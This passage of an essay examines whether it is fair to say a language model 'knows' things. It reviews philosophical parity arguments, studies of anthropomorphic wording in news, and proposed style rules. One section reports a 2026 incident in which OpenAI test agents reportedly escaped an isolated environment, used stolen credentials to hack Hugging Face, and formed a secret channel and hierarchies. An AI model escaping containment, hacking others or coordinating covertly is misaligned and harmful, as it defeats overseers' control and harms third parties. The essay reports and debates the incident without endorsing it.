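It is also less clear what the user is referring to. A plumber who hears that the upstairs thermostat is mistaken can go and open it, but "The assistant knows that I'm allergic to penicillin" gives much less indication of where to look. Lin distinguishes three places where such a fact could be: the network's weights, the text of the current conversation, or a separate store that the product keeps. The weights don't change during a conversation, so the allergy must be in one of the other two, and only the separate store would carry it over to the next conversation. Lin cites research in which users misunderstood what these kinds of memory store and reuse, which could matter to someone asking about antibiotics.

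This is the easiest difference from a thermostat to deal with. McCarthy's overheated house had several controllers, and talking about their beliefs made sense once he said which one he meant. Similarly, a writer can avoid the confusion by saying that the product has saved the allergy in its memory.

### When the wording changes the answer

Saying "it knows that p" is useful because it predicts behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. If Bob knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, he should say so in a pub quiz as well as on a visa form. Models are less dependable than people across situations like these. Storrs-Fox's *How To Think About Large Language Models* reports a talk at Oxford in which Shanahan said that models lack the stability human believers have in what they affirm, and gave this as a reason for hesitating to say that models believe things.

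A model's answers can vary with the wording of the question or with the random choice of tokens, and the two have different consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each name Australia's capital correctly 80% of the time across ten wordings of the question. Model A has an 80% chance of being right on every wording, while model B is always right on eight wordings and always wrong on the other two. If you ask model A the same question five times and take the majority answer, you will be right about 94% of the time. Repeating the question doesn't help with model B, because a user who happens to choose one of the bad wordings gets "Sydney" five times and may take the agreement as confirmation. "It knows, but it slips now and then" is a fair description of model A but not of model B, whose users need to know which wordings fail.

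Simple artifacts can depend on wording too. A search of a staff database for "Maria Lopes" may return nothing even though the database lists Maria Lopez. People blame the search, not the database, because there are rules for what counts as a proper query. Chatbots have no such rules, and companies sell them as programs that accept ordinary language. Any sensible wording is therefore a proper query, and a wrong answer counts against the claim that the model knows.

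Sometimes, though, a model fails because the test is faulty. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that research on language models has to overcome anthropocentric bias as well as anthropomorphism. Anthropocentric bias is, roughly, holding models to human standards without good reason and refusing to recognise abilities that differ from our own. One form, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model must lack an ability because it failed a test. A nervous student can fail an exam on material she knows well. Researchers take this possibility seriously for people, but Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers studying models almost always worry about the opposite error, which is crediting a model with an ability because it did well.

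Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether language models are sensitive to grammar. They asked a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences, without asking it a question. The second method often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail it while still giving the correct sentence a higher probability.

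Unequal test conditions can also make models look worse than people. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

The amount of computation matters too, even when the wording stays the same. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues tested a model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. One item was a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and has to buy larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model rated "jars" as more likely, and after more it rated "glow sticks", the correct answer, as more likely. Telling a model to "think step by step" probably helps for a related reason. A standard network can't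 solve many multi-step problems in a single pass, and the written steps give it more passes.

These experiments make "the model knew, but the test hid it" a reasonable explanation for a wrong answer, but it could also be used to excuse any wrong answer. Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. If a model prints "Sydney" only when it has to answer in a rhyming couplet, the rhyme is a plausible cause of the error. If it prints "Sydney" when the user asks "Which city is Australia's capital?" but not "What is the capital of Australia?", the change in wording adds no extra demand that could explain the error.

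Some cases are harder. Models did well on puzzles that involve continuing a pattern of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

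### The library also has the answer

The outcome of a parity argument depends on which artifact you start from. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues compare language models with libraries and printing presses, which they call cultural technologies, meaning tools that help people pass on what they have learned. A good library contains the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but hardly anyone would say that the library knows it. A critic can therefore use parity against the defenders, because a language model also holds information that people wrote down and so looks more like a library than a thermostat.

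In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the library view, on which a model's words get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, and then raise a problem for it. If a photocopier accidentally copies a page from a biography of Shakespeare, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. The obvious difficulty is that models often produce sentences that nobody has written. They answer it with an imaginary program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it gets its meaning from the human sentences that supplied its words and structure. They think a language model does something similar on a much larger scale.

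Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight is plausibly Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have got its reference from the training text. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

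A defender of the library view might say that the reference comes from some other human, whether a rater who helped train the model, an engineer who built it, the user who wrote the prompt, or the person reading the answer. Lederman and Mahowald reply to each suggestion. To argue against the user as the source, they imagine a random process that happens to produce the same prompt, and they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. They consider the reader the most promising candidate, but object that a reader could understand the same words just as well if the wind had blown them into the sand. People who agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning will not share these intuitions.

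According to interpretationism, a family of views that includes Dennett's, a thing has beliefs and intentions if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well enough. A falling apple doesn't qualify, because gravity explains its fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts it better. Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being right should become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions, but they don't say by how much. They also didn't measure how reliably models can do the first task they discuss. For a second task, in which a model names parts of a picture it has just drawn, they assume success to see what would follow.

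The argument gives less support to the Canberra sentence, because "Canberra" is an old name that millions of people have used, and the library view can explain a correct answer without attributing intentions to the model. The library view has more trouble when a user submits a travel plan that includes a morning at Parliament House in Sydney and the model moves the visit to Canberra. A library may contain all the information needed to correct the plan, but a librarian would have to notice the mistake.

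### Have language models earned the verb?

The comparison with thermostats can also favour the defenders. The intentional stance adds nothing to an engineer's predictions about a thermostat, but a person who assumes a chatbot is a helpful assistant who knows geography well will predict many of its answers, which nobody could do by working through its weights. If predictive value is what justifies the verb "know", language models have a better claim to it than thermostats do, and a critic who allows "the thermostat knows" but forbids "the model knows" rejects the better-justified use.

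Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, develops a version of this argument. The podcast Prosthetic Gods, in *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, introduces him as the first in-house philosopher at DeepMind, which makes chatbots. He starts with Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires must be real because attributing them to people predicts their behaviour so well. If attributing them to a model predicts its behaviour well too, that is some reason to think the model has them. A sceptic can reply that the network learned the patterns of human behaviour from human writing and mindlessly stitches them together. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result makes sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits older models that had no further training, which drifted from one voice to another. It is less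 convincing for current assistants, which keep up a consistent character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents.

Shevlin therefore thinks we can anthropomorphise models too little as well as too much. Someone who refuses to ascribe any mental states to models avoids false ascriptions but has no good explanation of why such ascriptions predict so much. He suggests treating models as "minimal cognitive agents", which may have beliefs and desires to some degree and perhaps little else.

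Chess computers are an awkward case for Shevlin, because ascribing a desire to win also predicts their moves. He answers that their "beliefs" are about a single game, whereas a language model's "beliefs" cover almost everything people write about and can combine to produce new ideas. At Shanahan's talk in Oxford, according to Storrs-Fox, the computer scientist Rahul Santhanam was happy to say that a chess computer can know the best move. The philosopher Anita Avramides warned the audience not to "sell our words cheap" by applying them to systems that are merely good enough.

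Successful prediction is also weaker evidence for a description if a simpler one predicts the same thing. "The model knows the capital of Australia" predicts the answer "Canberra", but so does "the model will print what a typical English text would say next". A better test is a case where the two descriptions predict different responses. Suppose a user writes, "I want to see the capital of Australia, so I'm flying to Sydney. What should I visit?" A program that only continued in the same spirit would list the Opera House and the Harbour Bridge, while a helpful assistant that knows the capital should mention that Sydney is not the capital. A sceptic could reply that typical texts sometimes correct people, but if the sceptic has to keep adding such clauses to match what the model does, it becomes simpler to say that the model knows the capital.

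None of this requires a model to work as a human mind does. Capraro rightly warns that similar output is not evidence of similar cognition. But Millière and Rathkopf argue that a different method isn't evidence of a missing ability either, and they call the assumption that it is "mechanistic chauvinism". A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person would add that way, whereas a program with an enormous table of memorised sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

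Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* quotes a paper by Adrian de Wynter, who built and trained a simple neural network inside the video game Age of Empires II. The paper's title is a parity argument in reverse: if language models have human-like attributes, then so does the game. The same would be true of LEGO bricks or the Greater Boston Area if someone could compute with them. De Wynter argues only that researchers who ascribe such attributes to models could be wrong, not that models lack them. The network in the game was too simple to give anyone a reason to say that Age of Empires II knows the capital of Australia. But if someone built one there that was large enough to answer questions as a chatbot does, an interpretationist would have to say that it knew things. People who find this absurd have a reason to reject interpretationism, much as Searle did when he considered the thermostat.

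### "We don't mean it literally" and "It's literally true"

People who cite watches and thermostats together are combining two different defences. Shanahan tolerates talk about what a watch realises because nobody means it literally, and on this defence "the model knows" is a figure of speech. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat could be legitimate in its own right, so on his defence "the model knows" can be true.

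Someone who says that a language model "knows" something, but doesn't mean it literally, can't use that claim as evidence that the model understands anything or that it lied. Their conclusions also have to pass McDermott's renaming test, and the figure of speech is harmless only if listeners recognise it as one.

Defenders of the non-literal reading still have to explain why the figure of speech works so well. In his Oxford talk, Shanahan proposed that chatbots role-play characters who know and believe things. Shevlin objects that role-play normally involves a performer. The audience at an improvised play doesn't think the angry character exists, but it does think the actor intends to seem angry, and that intention explains the performance. Santhanam raised the same difficulty, that playing a role may itself require beliefs and intentions. Defenders can appeal to training on human text instead,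 but must then show that this training is enough to explain how consistently current assistants behave.

Someone who says "it's literally true" doesn't have that problem, but needs a theory of what beliefs are, and philosophers don't agree on one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions. They treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question. On Fodor's theory, a belief must be made of parts that can recombine into other thoughts, so a model could behave exactly as if it knew the capital of Australia and have no beliefs at all. Someone who takes "the model knows" literally also can't defend it as shorthand when the model's answer changes with the wording of the question, and has to accept that the claim may be false.

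A successful literal defence of "know" wouldn't cover other mental words. Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" states such as belief, which we ascribe on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour, from "deep" ones such as nausea, which depend on particular bodily processes. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes a dispute in which this difference matters. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account of a security incident involving OpenAI's agents, and the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". The disputed words included "felt" and "self-sacrifice", and evidence that an agent literally knew a password wouldn't be evidence that it felt anything.

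The two defences also treat the full Canberra sentence differently. Someone who says "The model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it says Sydney" without meaning it literally should accept "The network usually produces 'Canberra', but it produced 'Sydney' this time" as a replacement, which doesn't accuse the model of lying. If they do mean it literally, they need evidence that the model still believed the capital was Canberra when it printed "Sydney", and further evidence to call the answer a lie.

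## Are readers misled, and should journalists avoid the word?

Saying that a machine "knows" something can mislead only people who encounter the phrase, so it matters how often journalists use it. Aune and colleagues (2025) searched a multibillion-word collection of online news for mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as their subject. They found "AI needs" 661 times and "ChatGPT knows" 32 times, which are tiny numbers for a collection of that size.

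Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*. They report anthropomorphic descriptions of AI in 74% of the abstracts from one year of a leading computational linguistics conference, and in 88% of 49 news articles about AI published in May and June 2023 by BBC News, the New York Times and the Register. Annotators gave every claim in these texts one of three labels. "We trained the model on the dataset" is not anthropomorphic. "The model learnt the class labels" is ambiguous, because experts read "learnt" as a technical term and other readers may not. "The model knows" is explicitly anthropomorphic, as are "understands", "writes" and "says".

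An article counted towards the 88% if it contained a single phrase of either the ambiguous or the explicit kind. Of the 756 claims in the news articles, 17.2% were ambiguous and only 7.3% were explicit, which makes 24.5% together. The articles averaged about 15 claims each. If every claim had an independent 24.5% chance of being anthropomorphic, the share of 15-claim articles with at least one such claim would be:

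1 − 0.755¹⁵ ≈ 0.985

So nearly every article would count as anthropomorphic, even though three quarters of the claims contained no such language. Length also explains much of the gap between journalists and researchers. In the abstracts, 22.7% of claims were anthropomorphic, about the same as in the news, but an abstract has only about six claims. Journalists did use the explicit phrases more often (7.3% of claims against 2.9%), and 23 of the 49 articles had at least one. The 74% figure for abstracts is probably a mistake, since the detailed counts show no anthropomorphic claims in 217 of 603 abstracts, which leaves 64% with at least one.

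The two studies therefore don't conflict. Aune and colleagues counted particular pairs of words in news of all kinds, most of which presumably has nothing to do with AI. Shardlow and colleagues counted articles about AI that contained any phrase from a very broad category. In their comments on one abstract, they even flag "enjoying" in a statement that a model gives good results while enjoying four times faster processing. The category is also hard to measure automatically. The automatic score behind Ibrahim and Cheng's counts correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings that Shardlow and colleagues derived from their annotators' labels.

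The most frequent of these phrases, "AI needs", may not describe a mind, since AI needs electricity in the way that a car needs petrol. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, nevertheless include "AI systems need more and more power every year" among their examples of misleading language, because it hides the people who build and use the systems. Their objection is to making AI systems the subject of the sentence, and it would apply equally to "AI systems consume more power every year", which has no mental verb.

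### What happened when people read both versions

Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, had already tested whether such language makes people trust a product. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two apps for online health diagnosis, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one using human terms and one avoiding them. Each of the 954 participants saw every pair, with one product, chosen at random, described in human terms and the other in plain terms. They said which product they would rather trust for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both. Emily Bender, a leading critic of such language, was one of the researchers.

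The human-sounding pitch won 51.0% of the choices about personal trust and 50.9% of the choices about output. Neither figure differs reliably from an even split.

One category of language, which the researchers called "cognizer", seemed to be an exception. It presents a machine as something that thinks, with verbs such as "know", "believe" and "decide". In the first study, participants preferred the products described this way 56.5% of the time for personal trust and 55% for output, but only the recommendation systems and personal assistants had such descriptions. In the second study, the researchers moved the wording to tutoring and shopping products, and the preference fell to 49.8% and 50.9%. The recommendation systems and assistants now had verbs of action instead, and participants who were asked about personal trust still preferred the human-sounding versions. The combined figures for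 "cognizer" language remain statistically significant, but Inie and colleagues trace this to the first study. Something about those products seems to have made people prefer the human-sounding descriptions, whichever verbs they used.

This experiment is good evidence that mental verbs alone don't make people choose a product. It is weaker evidence on whether those verbs mislead, because participants had to choose one product from each pair, and a reader who believed that both drones could think would still have picked one. Many participants explained their choices by what could go wrong. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people", which is a sensible reason unrelated to the wording.

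Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested a related kind of label by describing AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wording had no overall effect on people's judgments of the product, though it adds that effects may depend on the technology and on what researchers measure. "Trustworthy" usually describes people, but calling a car trustworthy is still quite different from saying that it knows something.

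Hou and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment so far. They recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science and kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine reading questions correctly. Each participant filled in a survey before and after reading seven or eight pages taken from three published articles. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. For each technology, the researchers edited the same articles into two versions. For example, where one version has nobody fully understanding how large models "think and make the decisions they do", the other has nobody fully understanding "the mechanisms behind them".

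The surveys had five groups of questions. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm. They said whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would equal or replace human workers such as doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. This produced thirteen measures. For each one, the estimated effect of the wording was:

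effect = (after − before, human-sounding text) − (after − before, plain text)

In an invented example, agreement with a statement on a five-point scale rises from 3.0 to 3.3 among people who read the human-sounding text and from 3.0 to 3.2 among the others. Only 0.1 of the first group's 0.3-point rise can be due to the wording.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect without showing that there isn't one. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

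BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

A BF₀₁ of 5 means the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one. This factor depends partly on how large an effect the researchers expect, so they repeated the analysis assuming smaller and larger effects and got generally similar results. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence.

When the researchers combined both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will equal human teachers. For the texts on language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on the question about teachers. With thirteen measures, one weak result in the other direction is not surprising. But one of the five inconclusive measures was the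 risk of losing control of AI, so the experiment leaves open whether describing a language model in human terms affects answers to that question.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles that warned of the dangers of AI. This group tested whether a single reading session could change people's views at all. The articles did change some people's views, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 for a shift towards a more negative view of AI's effect on society and about 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style.

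The check is more convincing for some questions than for others. The question about society was the same before and after, so the shift in its answers is hard to explain away. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys and always came in the same order, and the researchers had no comparison group for the warning text, so some of that shift could come from the questions. The warning text included several pages about AI systems that seek power, but it didn't clearly change answers about loss of control, so a change of verbs probably wouldn't either.

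Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who had read about language models in human terms didn't start using such terms any more than the others did, and the evidence for no difference was strong (a Bayes factor of about 18). The group that read the warnings wrote about the chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong too, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.671, is smaller than one they call weak elsewhere.

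### What nobody has tested

These experiments cast doubt on the popular claim that a few pages of human-sounding description will noticeably change what people think about AI. They don't bear on most of the critics' other claims.

None of Hou and colleagues' thirteen measures covered what readers thought was going on inside the system. A reader could give the same answers about jobs and safety testing in both surveys and still have come to believe that chatbots think. The complaint that the Canberra sentence misleads is about this kind of belief.

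None of these studies tested the verb "know" on its own. The edited articles differed in dozens of phrases, and Inie and colleagues put "know" in the same category as "believe" and "decide". A direct test would be easy to run. Half the participants would read that a model knows Canberra is the capital of Australia but says Sydney, and the other half would read how often it produced each answer. All of them would then say whether the model had lied, whether it would correct itself if asked again, and how much they would trust it on the length of Australia's rivers.

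The effects of long exposure are harder to study. About 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants had already used a chatbot, and most had presumably heard for years that AI thinks and learns. So the experiment compared people who read a little more of this language with people who read a little less. If repetition has an effect, much of it may have happened before the study began. The researchers also note that an effect too small for them to detect could still matter if millions of people read such descriptions every day.

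The participants also did not include vulnerable readers. They were adults who could read several pages of technical explanation and pass a test on it, while critics worry more about children, the elderly and people who are ill. Bender and Inie point to people prone to delusions, and to disastrous "therapeutic" exchanges with chatbots. But those people had long conversations with a program that calls itself "I", and a journalist's choice of verb would have little effect on such conversations.

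### What Bender and Inie want people to write

Bender and Inie object to the human terms partly for reasons that don't depend on measured changes of opinion. They think the terms are inaccurate, help companies sell their products, and hide the people responsible. In January 2026 they also claimed that such language "promotes misplaced trust", which fits poorly with the experiment they had published two years earlier. They cite other research in which people associated more competence with the term "artificial intelligence" than with terms such as "decision support systems", but that result concerns the name of the technology rather than the verbs used with it.

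In June, Bender and Inie (2026) followed with practical advice in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, which sorts anthropomorphic language into six categories and suggests replacements for most of them.

| Category | Common wording | What Bender and Inie suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | artificial intelligence; speech recognition; hallucination | probabilistic automation; automatic transcription; undesirable output |
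| Emotion | the chatbot struggles; I had to coax it | no replacement |
| Communication | answer; chatbot | output; conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor; co-creator | words for a tool that people use |
| Names | Claude | Anthropic's conversation simulator |

Some of these are clear improvements. "Automatic transcription" describes what the software produces, while "speech recognition" names an ability. Bender and Inie also recommend writing that a chatbot is "good for" a task rather than "good at" it, which raises the question of who finds it useful.

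Other replacements lose information. "Undesirable output" covers an invented court case, an insult and an overlong answer, while "hallucination", despite its faults, usually means that the program made something up. "False statement" would be clearer than either, though Bender and Inie might object to "statement". They defend "undesirable output" by saying that desirable and undesirable outputs differ only for the people who interpret them, with no fundamental difference inside the system. A journalist who adopts the phrase therefore also adopts a claim about how language models work.

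Bender and Inie replace "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they like partly for its "suitably gross acronym". They say they are open to other ideas for this term. A term chosen to put people off is a suggestive name of the kind McDermott complained about, but with the opposite purpose.

### Giddy agents and a style guide

The advice became topical within weeks. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his account of the incident, in which three successive "civilizations" of agents rose and fell.

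*Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of a criticism by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who objects to passages in which agents became "giddy with excitement", "naturally assumed" things, "desperately wanted" something or "died trying". Seth argues that they did none of this, and that they aren't alive, experience nothing, and do what their code tells them to do, as water runs down a slope. He says the language matters because it distracts attention from OpenAI's lax precautions, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

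Patel replied in an addendum to his essay. More than a thousand agents had set up a secret communication channel and organised themselves into hierarchies. Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would readily call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way. He saw no value in avoiding words for intention when "a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

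The words on Seth's list need very different kinds of evidence. A reporter can check "discovered" against the records. In a mocking summary that Marcus reprints, the investor Jared Kubin, who thinks the talk of civilizations is ridiculous, still writes that the AI "found" fourteen working access keys in public code. It's hard to see how else he could have put it briefly. No record could confirm "giddy with excitement", but a reporter can say, as Gizmodo does, that some of the agents' messages were in capital letters.

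Patel's defence doesn't cover "giddy" either, since the hack makes sense without it. But Seth's comparison with water is a poor guide to what happened. No programmer wrote instructions for attacking Hugging Face, and someone who thinks of the agents as water on a slope has no way to guess what they will do next.

Goedecke (2026) bases a practical defence on that last point. *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* argues that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as programs that follow their training data. He reports that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, some worked on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, some argued or refused to cooperate, and a hierarchy of planners and workers emerged. He adds that treating agents this way needn't involve any claim about minds, because people say that Amazon "wants" something without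 thinking that a company has feelings.

Goedecke's list would be stronger evidence if it ruled something out. Humans both cooperate and refuse to cooperate, so "human-like" fits either behavior, much as Dijkstra's imaginary physicists could explain any falling stone by calling it eager or lazy. Goedecke does say that people who think of AI this way arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, which would be much better evidence than a description that fits afterwards.

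The two camps also fear opposite errors. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 column for journalists, argues that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, worries about too little anthropomorphism as well as too much. Hurley quotes him as saying that people who see these systems only as tools will think of them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". Either could be right about some readers. The closest evidence comes from Hou and colleagues, who asked about losing control of AI. Their combined results favour no effect in either direction, and their results for language models alone are unclear.

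In September, editors at the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Shevlin pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a robot in the Transformers films, as mourning and loving. He wrote that people use such words all the time without meaning them literally, and that a style guide should distinguish the two uses. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that AIs "clearly" think and understand, and that a definition of "think" is flawed if it excludes systems that can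 solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems.

All three critics work for companies that sell AI, and Landymore has little patience with them. But Hurley found that employers are a poor guide to opinion on this question, so the replies have to be judged on their merits. Shevlin's colleague Atoosa Kasirzadeh had urged AI safety researchers a month earlier to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, insists that the technology is a tool.

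Rozenshtein's argument is the best of them, though it affects only half of what the AP wrote. Philosophers disagree about whether language models understand anything, and a style guide can't settle that, but editors can still ask writers to avoid a word because its meaning is disputed or because it hides the evidence, just as they ask writers to avoid "murderer" before a conviction. Shevlin's example is weaker. Everyone who watches a Transformers film knows that Optimus Prime is made up, so the review can't give anyone a false belief about a real machine, but many readers are unsure what a chatbot is. Ball's argument, if it works, supports using "think" and "understand" but doesn't affect the AP's denial of "feel" and "want".

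The AP's list of verbs doesn't include "know". The general instruction to avoid human characteristics presumably covers it, but the omission makes some sense. People have long said that a phone knows where it is or that a website knows their address, and removing every such phrase would give editors a lot of work for little benefit. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, the AP also told journalists what to write instead: they should describe the system's function and the quality of its results, name its makers, and say whom it might affect. A reporter could do all of this and still sometimes use "know".

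Avoiding human comparisons altogether is difficult even for people who want to. In Columbia Journalism Review, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli makes fun of the phrase "going rogue" by describing a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. She writes that the child had not escaped containment, but was just good at spotting patterns and highly motivated. Her joke still explains the behaviour of AI agents by comparing them to a person with a motive.

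### Does the wording protect the company?

Many of the critics are concerned less with whether models have minds than with who is to blame for what they do. Bender and Inie say that making software the subject of a sentence obscures the actions and accountability of the people who build and use it. Navaroli thinks journalists add to this problem when they borrow the companies' language. In response to Patel's essay, the economist Christian Catalini said that the agents did not want to escape, and that people should look instead at the researchers, who are locked in a race where security gets in the way.

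The reporting on the hack shows how easily this could happen. In the AP story that NPR carried, OpenAI says two of its models were "responsible" for the attack, and soon afterwards Hugging Face learns that OpenAI was "responsible". A model can be responsible in the sense of causing something, as a burst pipe causes a flood, but only people and companies can owe anyone an apology or compensation. A hurried reader of the headline, in which OpenAI blames its models "gone rogue", might not separate the two senses.

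Hou and colleagues tested something close to this. In one of their scenarios, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the place closed. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. If human-sounding language shifts blame to software, people who had read it should have ranked the AI system higher and the developer lower. The combined results favoured no effect for all three parties. For the texts on language models alone, the results favoured no effect for developers and were inconclusive for users and the AI system.

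That counts against the worry, but less than it seems to. Even the articles about catastrophic risks did not change the rankings of users and developers, so these rankings may just be hard to move. The questionnaire also listed the developer as a possible answer. Critics worry that people who read a story with software as its subject may never think of the developer, but a survey that names the developer reminds them before they answer. A better test would show people two versions of a news report about the hack and then ask who should have prevented it, without listing possible answers.

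The complaint is also only loosely connected to mental verbs. "OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face" casts the software as the culprit without any verb of thinking or knowing. An invented sentence such as "The agents knew the password because OpenAI's staff had left it within their reach" uses a mental verb but makes the company look careless. Saying that a dog wanted to bite doesn't excuse its owner. If a company's product tends to pursue goals its makers didn't intend, saying so in mental terms may even strengthen the case for holding the company responsible.

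Bender and Inie's own replacements don't always mention the developer. "The students used ChatGPT" moves the action from the software to the students, which may be fair in a story about cheating. But if a lawyer files a document with invented court cases, "the lawyer used ChatGPT" places all the responsibility on the lawyer and still leaves out the developer. The AP's instruction to say who built the system is the better remedy because it works with any verb.

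### The Canberra sentence, rewritten

Bender and Inie don't give a replacement for "know" in their list of examples. Their general advice is to describe software as carrying out calculations, to use "output" instead of "say", and to put people back into the story. "The model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it says Sydney" might then become:

"When a user typed a question about the capital of Australia, the company's conversation simulator output 'Sydney', which is wrong. For 19 of 20 other wordings of the question, it output 'Canberra'."

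With the new version, the writer no longer accuses anything of lying and can't confuse the network with the character whose lines it supplies. The writer also has to give evidence. Anyone who has only the one wrong answer will have nothing to put in the second sentence, and so had no basis for using the word "knows".

The rewritten version is longer and also less informative. "Knows" leads a reader to expect more right answers, while the rewritten version reports 21 outputs and leaves the reader to guess about the next one. It also no longer distinguishes clearly between a program that lacks the information and one that has it but fails to use it, which matters to a user deciding whether to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. "Conversation simulator" isn't neutral either, because it implies that no real conversation took place, which is one of the points in dispute.

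The experiments give journalists little reason to strike out every "know" in a news story. "The app knows your location" doesn't mislead anyone. Contrasting what a model knows with what it says deserves more care, because an ordinary reader will hear an accusation, though no experiment has checked how many do. A reporter who has the counts can print them next to the verb, or instead of it. A reporter without them can write, "Asked for the capital of Australia, the chatbot answered 'Sydney'. The capital is Canberra." This tells readers exactly what happened, although Bender and Inie would still object to "asked", "chatbot" and "answered".

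## What do honesty researchers measure when they say a model knows?

Reporters can often avoid the word "know", but honesty researchers find this harder because they have to distinguish lies from mistakes. Most use an operational definition, which defines a word by how the study measures it. There are several such definitions, so a model can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia by one but not by another.

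### Two documents from 2021

*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes standards for the statements of AI systems. It defines two of its central terms with short formulas, which in words are:

Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, it believes S.

Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, S is true.

A system that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia and said so would be honest but not truthful. This definition of honesty needs an account of belief, and *Truthful AI* takes no "strong position" on one. The paper says it is unclear what beliefs, if any, people could ascribe to systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It does expect a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict what a system does when working properly and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. This test is stricter than Dennett's intentional stance, which requires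 only that the beliefs predict behaviour.

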